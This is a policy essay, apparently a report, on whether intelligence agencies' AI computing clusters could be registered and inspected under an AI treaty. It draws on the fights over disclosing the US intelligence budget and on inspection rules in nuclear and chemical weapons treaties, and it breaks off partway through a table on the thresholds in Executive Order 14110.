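A pooled total that stops a foreign government from measuring the NSA's computing power could also hide a treaty violation, such as a project to train a large AI model in breach of the agreement. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, for example, needs about 130 megawatts, a tenth of the figure Amazon announced. Treaty partners would need to know at least the largest number of chips networked together within the pool, which Amazon did not announce.

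### The chip shortage in 2026

In May 2026 current and former officials told The New York Times that a shortage of advanced chips had kept the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and the agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for buildings that could run them. The White House had approved a secret $9 billion request, which Congress still had to approve, and was moving $800 million from other purposes to get computing capacity sooner. The full report appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026).

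At the rate in Amazon's announcement, $50 billion for 1.3 gigawatts, $9 billion would pay for about 230 megawatts and $800 million for about 20. The larger figure is between three and four times the maximum power of the Utah site. Anyone could have made this estimate from the news report and Amazon's announcement. It is crude, because the $9 billion was only partly for Grace Blackwell infrastructure and the report doesn't specify how the agencies would divide it.

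The report also shows why a data hall's power capacity can be a misleading measure of its ability to run AI. A rack of Grace Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. The NSA's 2009 plan for Utah allowed 300 watts per square foot, so one of these racks would use the allowance for 400 square feet. A hall can therefore have plenty of power but be unable to run the newest chips without expensive rebuilding. A register that listed only technical load would have made the agencies look well equipped for AI when, according to their own officials, they were not.

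A foreign government could learn from this that American analysts were probably missing things, since the report says AI is particularly valuable for finding overlooked intercepts. How the foreign government could use that knowledge is less clear. Sending sensitive messages during the shortage would be risky, because if the NSA had stored the intercepts, it could search them again when the chips arrived. The report also said that the money was coming, although even with immediate approval the new data centers would take a long time to build.

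The agencies had not chosen to disclose the shortage. The NSA, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to comment, and so did Amazon, citing the classified nature of the work. A White House spokesman, Steven Cheung, condemned the leak and called the report's claims unverified. He did not identify any harm from the leak, but explaining the harm fully might have revealed more than the leak did. The people who spoke may have wanted to help the agencies, since public concern about a shortage makes it easier to get $9 billion from Congress. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist of the NSA, was quoted by name saying that the agencies needed the best chips.

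### Chosen and compulsory disclosure

Agencies seem somewhat more willing to tolerate publicity about their size when it gets them suppliers, staff or prestige than when it benefits someone else. The NSA fought the release of Bluffdale's water bills, although they contained cruder information than the TOP500 did. But much of the publicity came from companies promoting themselves. HP used the Swedish cluster to advertise its servers, and Amazon's announcement was aimed at investors as well as agencies. The agencies could presumably have forbidden this in their contracts. Their not doing so suggests that they expected little harm from these particular facts.

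Agencies can reasonably reply that they released the least harmful facts. If the NSA let a company mention one ordinary machine, that doesn't mean the agency could safely disclose all its machines. A treaty declaration would also differ from these disclosures in four ways.

Declaring clusters would be compulsory, so an agency wouldn't be allowed to stop. The NSA's disappearance from the TOP500 after June 1998 didn't show whether it had bought a faster computer, because many owners never submit their machines. If the NSA disappeared from a compulsory register, its partners would know it had closed its clusters or broken the agreement.

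Completeness matters more, because a voluntary list only sets a minimum for an agency's computing, while a complete register also sets a maximum, which is much more useful to a codemaker. A codemaker who knows that an agency has at least 10,000 chips has to allow for a million, but one who knows it has exactly 10,000 can calculate which key lengths are safe, and may decide to keep using a weak cipher for another year. This could help the agency, which would go on reading messages that a more frightened adversary would have protected. An agency with much more computing than its adversaries believed would lose from a complete register.

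Honest annual declarations would also show the real trend over time. The TOP500 comes out twice a year, but the 11 lists that include the NSA contain only the machines that someone submitted, so the trend they show is misleading.

Finally, inspectors might check a declaration. An adversary can't be sure that a press release is accurate or that a leaked report of a shortage isn't a deception. Verification would remove such doubts about a declaration, for the agency's enemies as well as its treaty partners.

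These are good reasons to expect a register to do more harm than a press release, but they also make a register useful. A voluntary list can't support a limit on AI, because a state could leave out the clusters that matter. For example, Chinese centers have largely stopped submitting new machines to the TOP500 in recent years, and the other countries on the list can do nothing about it. A register would at least give the United States the same information about its rivals that they received about it. The NSA received no comparable information in return when its CM-5 became public.

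Negotiators could reduce the harm by recording size in wide bands, such as 10,000 to 20,000 H100-equivalents, 20,000 to 40,000, and 40,000 to 80,000. An agency that grew from 21,000 to 39,000 would report no change, and a codemaker would have to plan for the top of the band. Moving up a band would still reveal that a cluster had just passed a known size. With annual declarations, however, adversaries would know only that it passed 40,000 at some point in the year. An agency that expected to cross the line could also buy enough chips at once to land well inside the next band.

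## The US intelligence budget total, published since 2007

For half a century after the Second World War, the US government refused to publish how much it spent on intelligence. Officials later argued in court that a series of yearly totals would reveal trends, and they won in 1999. But the government has published a total every year since 2007, so outsiders can compare the harm that officials predicted with what followed. The same objection can be made to a register that shows a computing cluster growing.

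### Two totals and a refusal

In 1996 a bipartisan commission created by Congress unanimously recommended publishing each year the amount the president requested for intelligence and the amount Congress appropriated. Its members included Lew Allen, a former NSA director. President Clinton's intelligence chief then announced that the president believed publishing the appropriation "will not, in itself, harm intelligence activities", but nobody released the figure. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued when the CIA refused. His lawyer recounted this history in a later court brief, *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Summary Judgment* (Martin, 1999).

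On 15 October 1997, the day its sworn defense was due in court, the CIA gave the total intelligence budget for fiscal 1997 as $26.6 billion. George Tenet, who headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, said the administration would "draw a firm line at the top line", according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). He also said he would consider future releases only after determining whether they could cause harm by showing trends over time, a condition the CIA later quoted in court.

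Tenet released the 1998 total, $26.7 billion, the following March, after Aftergood threatened another suit. Aftergood then asked for the 1999 request and appropriation, and Tenet refused. Press reports had already put the 1999 total at around $29 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Lessons of Intelligence Budget Secrecy* (2000). That would be a rise of about 9 percent, compared with less than 0.4 percent for the 1998 total Tenet had released.

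### Tenet's reasons

In *Declaration of George J. Tenet*, sworn on 6 April 1999, Tenet classified the figures as Confidential, the lowest of the three classification levels. He argued that foreign governments would learn from an increase that the United States considered its intelligence programs inadequate, and from its size how inadequate it considered them. Martin replied that intelligence officials already described their weaknesses to Congress in public every year when they asked for more money.

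Tenet next made a mosaic argument, that foreign analysts could combine the totals with press reports and spies' information to work out the cost of particular programs. For example, if Congress appropriated $400 million more than the president had requested, and reporters had learned of one added program, readers might conclude that it cost $400 million. That inference works only if Congress changed nothing else, because the difference between the two totals is the net of every addition and cut. In fiscal 2025 the request for the larger of the two intelligence programs was $73.4 billion and the appropriation was $73.3 billion. The $0.1 billion difference could be the net of billions in additions and slightly larger cuts.

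He also argued that publication would free foreign spies to work on something else. This could be true of any secret, however trivial, so it can't help anyone decide which facts deserve protection.

Tenet's more interesting argument was that publishing the total could help reveal where the money is hidden. Congress conceals it inside other lines of the federal budget, and only a limited number of lines can hold it. An analyst could list the suspicious ones, add them up and check the guess against the official total. Suppose 40 lines are suspect, each either all intelligence money or none. That allows about a trillion (2⁴⁰) combinations. If the possible sums run up to $50 billion, a total rounded to the nearest $0.1 billion can take about 500 values, so roughly two billion combinations would fit it on average. A second year's total would leave about four million, and after five years probably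 only the right one would remain.

Tenet therefore had a point when he warned about repeated disclosures, but the calculation assumes that the same lines hide the money every year. According to Martin, former director James Woolsey had said that what counted as tactical military intelligence could vary from year to year. The CIA had submitted a reconstruction of the budget by John Pike, an analyst at Aftergood's organization, as an example of what the total would help analysts do. Pike said he had tried and failed to find the hidden amounts using the 1997 and 1998 totals.

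Tenet said he released the 1998 figure because it barely differed from the previous one and because nothing in press reports would connect it with particular programs. This test was consistent, but it would allow publication mainly in years when the number had hardly changed, when taxpayers would learn least from it. Martin accused the CIA of trying to hide a large increase from the public.

Judge Thomas Hogan ruled for the CIA in November 1999. The Federation of American Scientists reported that he had asked at the hearing how he was to know whether the feared damage was "a realistic concern". He reviewed classified affidavits that Aftergood could not see, according to the *Memorandum Opinion* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Loeb's *Intelligence Budget Can Be Secret, Judge Rules* (1999) reported that Hogan relied on the director's broad power to protect the intelligence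 process. The Washington Post editorial *Cloak Over the CIA Budget* (1999) called the total "something of an open secret" and said that winning did not make the CIA's position any more defensible. The classified affidavits may have contained better reasons than the public one, but outsiders cannot check.

### A jump in one program and in many

The trend argument is strongest when the total is small. If a single program spent $500 million, $520 million, $495 million and $510 million in successive years, and then $810 million, an analyst would conclude that it had bought something for about $300 million. Rival codemakers who knew that the program did codebreaking might then replace their older ciphers.

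The government might instead publish only the sum of *n* such programs. If each program's budget usually changes by about $25 million a year, independently of the others, some increases and cuts cancel, and the sum usually changes by about 25 × √*n* million dollars. That change grows more slowly than the total, but with enough programs it becomes large enough to hide the purchase.

| Programs in the total | Total | Usual yearly change | $300 million purchase, as a multiple of the usual change |
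|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.5 billion | $25 million | 12 |
| 4 | $2 billion | $50 million | 6 |
| 25 | $12.5 billion | $125 million | 2.4 |
| 100 | $50 billion | $250 million | 1.2 |

Real program budgets do not change independently, because Congress often raises or cuts many of them together. This makes the total more erratic and individual purchases harder to detect. *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*, a table from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists yearly appropriations for the National Intelligence Program, which funds agencies such as the CIA and NSA. From 2007 to 2025 the median year-to-year change was about $2.6 billion, almost nine times the imaginary purchase. In 2013 automatic budget cuts unrelated to any new system removed $3.7 billion. The main construction contract for the Utah Data Center was worth about $1.2 billion over several years, so it would be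 hard to find in these figures.

A large enough purchase would still be visible in the published total. Adding the secret $9 billion request for AI computing to a single year's appropriation would produce a bigger increase than any in ODNI's table.

In April 2026 the government published a far larger increase than the one Tenet had withheld. The request for the Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations, rose 49 percent, from $33.6 billion for fiscal 2026 to $50 billion for 2027. The Department of War, a second name for the Department of Defense, said in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* that releasing the total "does not jeopardize any classified activities". It kept all other figures classified. The Yeshiva World's *$50 Billion Secret*, a reprinted news report, complained that taxpayers could not tell what had caused the increase.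 A foreign analyst with only the total would have the same difficulty. The public totals do not show whether the $9 billion AI request accounts for part of the increase, and it would explain only a little over half.

### From the courtroom to the 2007 law

Aftergood kept suing, and when he sought the fiscal 2002 total, he pointed out that the Department of Energy published its own intelligence appropriation every year. In papers posted by the Federation of American Scientists, his witness A. Bryan Siebert stated that publishing the figure had not exposed the department's classified programs. The CIA replied that Tenet had a "panoramic view of all the relevant information" that Aftergood and his witnesses lacked. That reply is the best general defense of the mosaic argument, because an outsider can't judge how much one fact adds without knowing what an adversary already has.

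Another of Aftergood's cases weakens that defense. He had requested the intelligence budgets from 1947 to 1970, and in February 2005 Judge Ricardo Urbina let the CIA withhold them because they would reveal intelligence methods, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Public denied access to CIA's decades-old budget information* (2005). Urbina made an exception for the CIA's 1963 budget of $550 million. The CIA had said it could not disclose that figure, but Aftergood's organization, helped by a historian, showed that the government had quietly declassified and released it years before (*CIA Budget Revealed 42 Years Late*, 2005).

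In 2004, the 9/11 Commission recommended that the government publish both the overall intelligence budget and the amounts for individual agencies. Congress accepted only the first part. Section 601 of a 2007 law requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish the National Intelligence Program's total appropriation within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. The first figure published under the law was $43.5 billion, for fiscal 2007.

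Congress also required the government to publish its intelligence budget request, which it first did in February 2011. The Pentagon publishes a total for the Military Intelligence Program too, although no statute requires it to publish the appropriation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* gives $78.1 billion for the National Intelligence Program. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget* gives $30.9 billion for the military program, for a combined total of $109 billion.

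The published totals include increases in the national program of about 9 percent in 2008, 2018 and 2023, roughly the size of the increase that Tenet had withheld. No official seems to have publicly identified any damage from publishing them. The agencies could have kept any harm secret, as with the Bluffdale water records, so the government's conduct is better evidence than the absence of reported damage. The 2007 law let the president waive or postpone a year's disclosure by telling Congress that it would damage national security. ODNI's table has a figure for every year since, so no president appears to have waived disclosure.

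Officials can reconcile this record with Tenet's position by arguing that publishing the total is safe because the agencies keep everything below it secret, and that in 1999 he was weighing one year's figure against that year's press reports. Critics can answer that a danger that disappeared as soon as Congress required publication was probably never serious. The critics have the better case about the total, since several later increases were as large as the one Tenet feared to reveal. But the record does not show what would happen if agencies published their individual budgets.

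Before 2007, opponents of disclosure also predicted that publishing one total would lead to demands for ever more detail. George Carver, a former senior CIA official, wrote that the process "could never be arrested". The government has since added the request and the military totals but little else. When ODNI published the fiscal 2027 request, in *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), it ruled out disclosing any other classified figures from that budget, much as Tenet had in 1997. An agreement requiring only a few facts about each cluster would not necessarily lead to one requiring everything, though treaty partners would have more leverage than Aftergood did.

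### The itemized budget

In August 2013 The Washington Post published parts of a 178-page summary of the fiscal 2013 intelligence budget, which the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The total of $52.6 billion was already public. According to TheBlaze's *Revealed the Black Budget for 16 U.S. Spy Agencies* (2013), the newly disclosed figures included $14.7 billion for the CIA and $10.8 billion for the NSA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* pointed out that the NSA figure was not much of a surprise, since a news report that June had estimated the agency's budget at about $10 billion.

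The program figures in the summary were much more revealing than the total. They showed growth in two NSA codebreaking programs, which the 2015 Diffie–Hellman paper used as evidence. The $52.6 billion request was 2.4 percent below the previous year's appropriation, so an analyst who saw only the total might have guessed that codebreaking was shrinking too.

Some of the document's text was probably more dangerous than its numbers. According to the Press Herald, which carried the Post's story, the document described the agencies' successes and failures and their performance against goals set by the president and Congress. An adversary would rather know which of its activities American intelligence can't see than how much the United States spends on watching them. A register of clusters would not include information about the agencies' performance or blind spots.

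James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Post that the budgets were classified because they "could provide insight" into American priorities, capabilities and sources, according to a reprint by TRANSCEND Media Service. He did not identify a particular loss. The Post withheld some of the document after officials raised concerns, so the published parts do not fully show what effect releasing an itemized budget would have.

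A register entry for one cluster would be more like a single program's budget than the national total. Entries from an agency with only one or two registered clusters would resemble the first row of the table, where a $300 million purchase is 12 times the usual change. Such an agency would therefore benefit most from wide size bands.

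## How nuclear and chemical inspection rules protected unrelated secret sites

An intelligence agency that could accept registering a computing cluster's size as a broad range might still refuse an inspection to verify it. Negotiators of nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have dealt with this conflict for decades, because inspectors looking for missiles, nerve gas or uranium may have to enter sites that hold unrelated secrets. Inspecting a codebreaking center under an AI agreement would raise the same problem.

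### When inspection prevents a deal

Rival states rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though a limit would save money for both. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but they may also reveal weaknesses in its defenses that a rival could exploit in a war or an arms race.

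In their model, one state may secretly build a weapon while another watches. In each period the secret program succeeds with probability *λ*, and everyone then knows about it. If it doesn't succeed, the watcher detects it with probability *τ*. The cheat's chance of exposure is therefore *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*), and exposure costs it *S*, the reward for complying. Let *k* be the cost of the program and *G* the gain from having the weapon instead of being punished. If both sides care about the future nearly as much as the present, cheating doesn't pay as long as

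[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Suppose *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 10, *k* is 1 and *G* is 60. The right side is then 5, and the watcher needs at least a 44 percent chance of detecting a program that is still under way. If the weapon is worth more and *G* is 100, the watcher needs at least an 89 percent chance.

Better monitoring creates the opposite problem, because the watcher may prefer to exploit what it learns. If the watcher would do so at any detection rate above 60 percent, the two states in the example could agree on any rate from 44 to 60 percent when *G* is 60, but on no rate when *G* is 100.

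The trade-off does not always prevent a deal. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the upper limit would disappear, and a deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat. And if satellites and spies already provide enough information to reach the lower limit, a deal does not need inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain the naval treaties between the world wars this way. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so foreign agents could count them.

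The severity of the trade-off depends largely on which other secrets a state has "colocated" with the thing the treaty limits. Iraq in the 1990s was an extreme case. Its Special Security Office both hid the country's weapons programs and protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated the concealment could also learn how to get past his security. Saddam had reason to fear this, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which he no longer had. An intelligence agency could fairly cite Iraq as proof that inspectors sometimes spy, though the case also shows that refusing inspectors can make a state look guilty.

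A codebreaking hall would be difficult too, since the machines the agreement counts are the same ones that do the secret work. An agency may also want to hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some of its stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which was acceptable only while other countries didn't know. An agency short of modern AI chips might oppose inspections for the same reason.

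The talks on the INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, show how negotiators can reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile-related sites. American officials considered what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. The CIA recommended doing without inspections. In the second round, the Americans asked for access to only one production facility. They devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

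Soviet leaders changed their minds partly because they concluded that their military was resisting inspections more to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. Their fears had rested largely on the military's own estimate of the risk. If the NSA said that an inspection would be too dangerous, someone outside the agency would have to examine the claim in the same way.

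### Coordinates exchanged in confidence

On 31 July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. The same day they signed a separate agreement to exchange the geographic coordinates of the facilities declared under the treaty, with diagrams of those open to inspection. Each diagram was due within 30 days and had to show, to scale, the site's boundary and its road and rail entrances, according to treaty text posted by the Federation of American Scientists. For a missile base, the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* also required the diagram to show the major roads between the maintenance facility and the silos.

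Moscow wanted these details kept from the public. The United States normally left such information about its own facilities unclassified, according to an official commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*. The Senate received the full text and the coordinates, along with a classified analysis. The public got a line in the treaty's list of documents that marked the agreement "Confidential, published separately", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Associated Documents*.

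Each government told its main enemy where its nuclear bases were while keeping the figures from its own citizens. An AI agreement could copy this rule, but secrecy from the public would do little for a codebreaking agency, which worries mainly about foreign governments, including some that would be treaty partners.

The superpowers' exchange of silo coordinates is better evidence against fear of attack as a reason for secrecy. Each side gave the other the coordinates it needed to aim warheads at the silos, which suggests that the risk of being targeted is a poor reason, by itself, to withhold the location of a codebreaking hall. But the coordinates revealed little new, because silos can't move and each side's satellites had been photographing the other's for years. The exchange is therefore no precedent for revealing a cluster that nobody has found.

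American intelligence officials had worried about inspections since the start of the Cold War. The CIA wrote in a 1951 estimate that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviets less room for concealment but carry a greater risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US". The later treaties reduced that risk by restricting where inspectors could go. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) explains that inspectors under START and related treaties visited only declared facilities, while satellites and other intelligence methods had to find any secret ones. The NSA's buildings were not subject to inspection because they held no missiles, but an AI agreement can't protect the agency in the same way, since those buildings contain chips.

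According to Baker, START also let a party suspend almost the whole verification system while it dispersed its nuclear forces to protect them in a crisis, on the understanding that this would be rare. An intelligence agency could ask for a similar right, such as postponing a visit during a war. Its partners would at least know when it had used the right, which they would not know under a permanent exemption.

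Both sides exchanged the data for years. START expired in 2009, and its successor, New START, protected coordinates, unique identifiers and site diagrams in much the same way but let each party publish its own totals. *Where is the New START data* (2011) pointed this out when the US figures had not appeared. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that Russia made its last data exchange in March 2022, halted inspections that August and suspended its part in the verification system in February 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026. A state can stop sending updates but can't take back what it has already declared, so an agency has to judge a register entry by what a partner could do with it after the agreement collapses.

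### Managed access at suspected chemical sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, goes further than START because its inspectors aren't limited to declared sites. According to a workshop summary from the Office of Justice Programs, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any facility on another member's territory, declared or undeclared. A member that suspected chemical weapons work at the NSA's headquarters could request an inspection there.

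The United States had proposed an even stronger rule in its 1984 draft, which called for challenge inspections of government facilities at any time, with no right of refusal. The Office of the Secretary of Defense supported "unimpeded" access. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department opposed it, because a Soviet complaint about chemical weapons would have been enough to open "sensitive, non-CW related military or intelligence facilities". They also thought the United States shouldn't propose a rule it couldn't accept itself. American negotiators sometimes made such proposals assuming Moscow would refuse, but in August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted mandatory challenge inspections. By 1991 Washington was asking for weaker rules. Britain had meanwhile rehearsed inspections at its own sensitive military sites and promoted a compromise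 called managed access.

Under the resulting rules, set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspected state may take whatever measures it needs to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, it must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the suspicion in another way. For example, it can lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. No citizen of the accusing or accused state may serve on the inspection team, and inspectors may not seek or record information clearly unrelated to chemical weapons.

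The annex lists measures that a host may take. They would work unevenly in a codebreaking hall.

| Measure in the chemical treaty | Effect in a codebreaking hall under an AI agreement |
|---|---|
| Remove sensitive papers from offices | Protects the agency and costs the inspectors nothing |
| Cover equipment, including computers | Hides the make of the machines, but also the chips that inspectors came to count |
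| Log off computers | Hides the work in progress, which may be what inspectors need to check |
| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Would need an instrument that reports only whether a banned activity took place |
| Let inspectors choose some buildings at random | Works for racks as well as buildings |
| Admit only individual inspectors to some areas | Limits how many people learn anything |

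Computers were incidental to a chemical inspection, so a host could log off and cover them without hiding any nerve gas. In an AI inspection, the computers would be the evidence, so inspectors would learn almost nothing if the host logged off and covered them all.

Random choice is the most useful measure on the list. If a tenth of the racks in a hall held undeclared chips, inspectors who opened 30 racks chosen at random would find at least one with a probability of

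1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent.

In a hall of 1,000 racks, inspectors would check 30 at random and see nothing of the other 97 percent. They would have only a 3 percent chance of finding a single bad rack, but training a large AI model takes many racks, which would make finding at least one more likely.

The timetable is less suitable for computing clusters. The host learns which site the inspectors want at least 12 hours before they land, and must let them in no later than 108 hours after they arrive, so it could have five days' warning. Many chemicals leave traces in soil and pipes for much longer than that, but an operator can stop an AI training run and delete the files in minutes. The inspectors may also check vehicles leaving the site, but not people on foot or in their own cars, so racks would be hard to remove unnoticed but a finished model would be easy to carry out on a drive.

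No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, discussed one after the April 2018 attack on Douma and called such a request "uncharted territory". No accuser has therefore tested the protection that the American intelligence agencies obtained for their sites. The closest evidence comes from rehearsals and studies. The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress, wrote a paper at the request of the congressional intelligence committees. It accepted that intrusive inspections could expose companies' trade secrets but concluded that preparing in advance could ease the problem. An agency that knew its cluster was on a register could prepare in the same way, by deciding years ahead what to cover and which evidence to offer instead.

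### The American exclusion in nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons aren't using civilian nuclear material to build them. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had run a secret weapons program in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to a wide range of nuclear-related places at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also ask to visit other locations, where they first take environmental samples. According to Baker, a state that can't provide access to one of these other locations must try to satisfy the agency at adjacent locations or by other means.

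The United States signed its own version in 1998, and it took effect in 2009. The text is almost the same, but it excludes any case in which the IAEA would gain access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States", or to locations or information associated with them. The military and the nuclear weapons laboratories had the most to protect. Environmental sampling was a particular concern because dust from a building can reveal which materials people handled there years earlier. Congress applied the exclusion to sampling in its 2006 implementing law. Inspectors also come from many countries, and American officials knew from Iraq how an intelligence service could use an inspection team.

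An exclusion protects a secret site much more than managed access does. Under the chemical treaty, a host that covers a machine still has to show that the machine isn't being used to break the rules. Under the nuclear protocol's exclusion, the United States can leave out the whole site without providing further evidence, though it may choose managed access instead. The protocol doesn't name an outside party to decide what counts as national security.

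Other states could tolerate such a broad clause because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so an excluded American site could not be hiding a forbidden weapons program. The United States accepted inspections mainly to set an example and to answer a complaint about fairness. Baker recounts that countries without nuclear weapons feared inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, so the nuclear-armed states volunteered their own civilian plants. The standard protocol for countries without nuclear weapons allows managed access but has no such exclusion. Under an AI agreement that set the same limits for everyone, an excluded cluster could be hiding a violation, so the American clause is a weak precedent for exempting intelligence clusters.

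The government does not publish the number of sites it has excluded. More is known about what it was willing to declare, because in 2009 the Government Printing Office accidentally posted the draft list of civilian nuclear sites and activities online. Steven Aftergood, who had sued for disclosure of the intelligence budget, drew attention to the document, which was more than 260 pages long and labeled "highly confidential". Some nuclear experts thought the leak posed little danger because the outlines of the most sensitive information were already public. The leak came from the American government, after the president had sent the list to Congress, and not from the foreign inspectors it was meant for.

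### Counting missiles and watching chips

Baker argues that secrecy would be a manageable problem for AI treaties, given the right preparations. Baker calls a problem manageable if some nuclear verification system faced a similar or greater difficulty, and states adopted that system and it worked. Nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were. Inspectors have worked close to secret centrifuge and warhead designs, under escort, with equipment that the host had checked and cameras that sent no live pictures abroad. By the IAEA's own account, in a report that Baker quotes, nobody has substantiated a leak of the agency's confidential inspection data since 1970.

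This test covers only the systems that states adopted. Coe and Vaynman also studied failed negotiations and found the trade-off in nearly every Cold War negotiation. The nuclear record is better evidence that states can solve the problem than that they usually will. Baker's conclusion also depends on someone developing ways to check AI chips without exposing the owner's data.

Missiles were easier to check than chips because the treaties limited how many there were. New START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile under a soft cover that hid their technical features, and the count was enough to check compliance. Inspectors could also count chips under a cover that left serial numbers visible. But an AI agreement may also restrict how chips are used, and from outside the rack a processor training a model looks the same as one testing cryptographic keys. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman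 and Volpe (2023) ask how such overlap between civilian and military uses affects cooperation. The overlap is large in computing, where banks, hospitals and codebreakers use the same chips.

Baker proposes building the check into the chip, for instance as a tamper-evident log of its activity. A codebreaking agency would find this harder to accept than an escorted inspector, because the log would record the work the agency most wants to hide. The agency would also have to run its most secret programs on hardware that foreigners had approved. A method that let inspectors confirm one fact from the log without reading the rest would remove much of this objection, but both sides would have to trust it, and a flaw could expose the whole log.

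A simpler test, more like the INF sensor than a log, might be enough for some intelligence clusters. Inspectors could check the cables and switches at a few randomly chosen racks, with everything else covered, and confirm that the links were too slow for training a large AI model. They would learn very little about what the hall was used for. A cluster used for key search could pass this test, but one built for the linear algebra in the Diffie–Hellman attack would fail because it needs fast links. It would need some other form of proof, perhaps under the differentiated verification for sensitive clusters that one draft AI agreement proposes.

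## National-security exemptions in AI laws and data-center reporting rules

Several governments have had to decide whether rules on AI and data centers should apply to secret work. In 2023 the United States ordered companies to report large computing clusters. The European Union (EU) regulates AI systems and separately collects energy data from data centers. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organization distinct from the EU, has an AI convention. None of these rules clearly requires an intelligence agency to declare its own computers. The reasons differ, and few have much to do with the secrecy argument.

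### Reporting clusters under Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023). Each report had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, which is roughly what a treaty register would contain.

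Until Commerce set its own conditions, a cluster qualified if its machines were in one data center, were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations a second "for training AI". An idle cluster would still have qualified, because the threshold was based on theoretical capacity.

Section 4.2 neither mentioned federal agencies nor exempted national security. It probably did not cover the NSA, even though the agency is an "entity" in ordinary English. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from "any person", and American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government. The president could also find out what the NSA owned without a reporting rule. A neighboring section on guidelines for testing AI did exempt AI used in national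 security systems. An agency could argue that the drafters left such an exemption out of section 4.2 because they never meant the section to apply to agencies, though a critic could argue that the omission shows they did.

Contractors such as Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which runs machines for the NSA, would apparently have had to report those machines if they had exceeded the threshold, because section 4.2 made no exception for classified customers.

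The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could be used for malicious hacking. The rule would presumably have covered a foreign signals-intelligence agency that rented an American cluster to train such a model.

### Integer operations and codebreaking

The order defined an integer operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving only whole numbers. The drafters probably included integer operations because AI chips can do much of their arithmetic in short integers, and a company could otherwise have understated a cluster's computing power. But codebreaking is also mostly integer arithmetic, so the definition might seem to cover the NSA's special-purpose machines.

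The phrase "for training AI" makes this less likely, because its most natural reading counts only capacity usable for training, which excludes chips that can only test keys. Without that phrase, the definition could have covered such chips, because it set no minimum size for an integer. Testing one DES key takes very roughly 10,000 single-bit steps. If each step counted as an operation, a machine testing 10¹⁶ keys a second would reach 10²⁰ operations a second. It could try every DES key in about seven seconds.

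General-purpose codebreaking machines would usually have fallen far below the threshold. For example, the 2019 estimate for attacking a 1,024-bit prime in a year implied about 47,000 ordinary servers. If each of a server's 128 cores did eight 64-bit operations per cycle at 3 billion cycles a second, the total would be

47,000 × 128 × 8 × 3 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second,

about 700 times too few. A threshold set for AI could therefore leave out a powerful codebreaking machine without any exemption.

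A codebreaking hall full of AI chips would be different, because the order counted the chips' computing capacity regardless of their use. The number of H100s needed to fall under the order depended on the length of the numbers used to measure speed, since a chip can do more operations a second on shorter numbers. It also depended on whether one used the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise, which include multiplications by zero that the chip skips, a feature called sparsity. The order did not specify which count to use.

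| Operations counted | Per H100, each second | H100s needed for 10²⁰ | Power at 1.3 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
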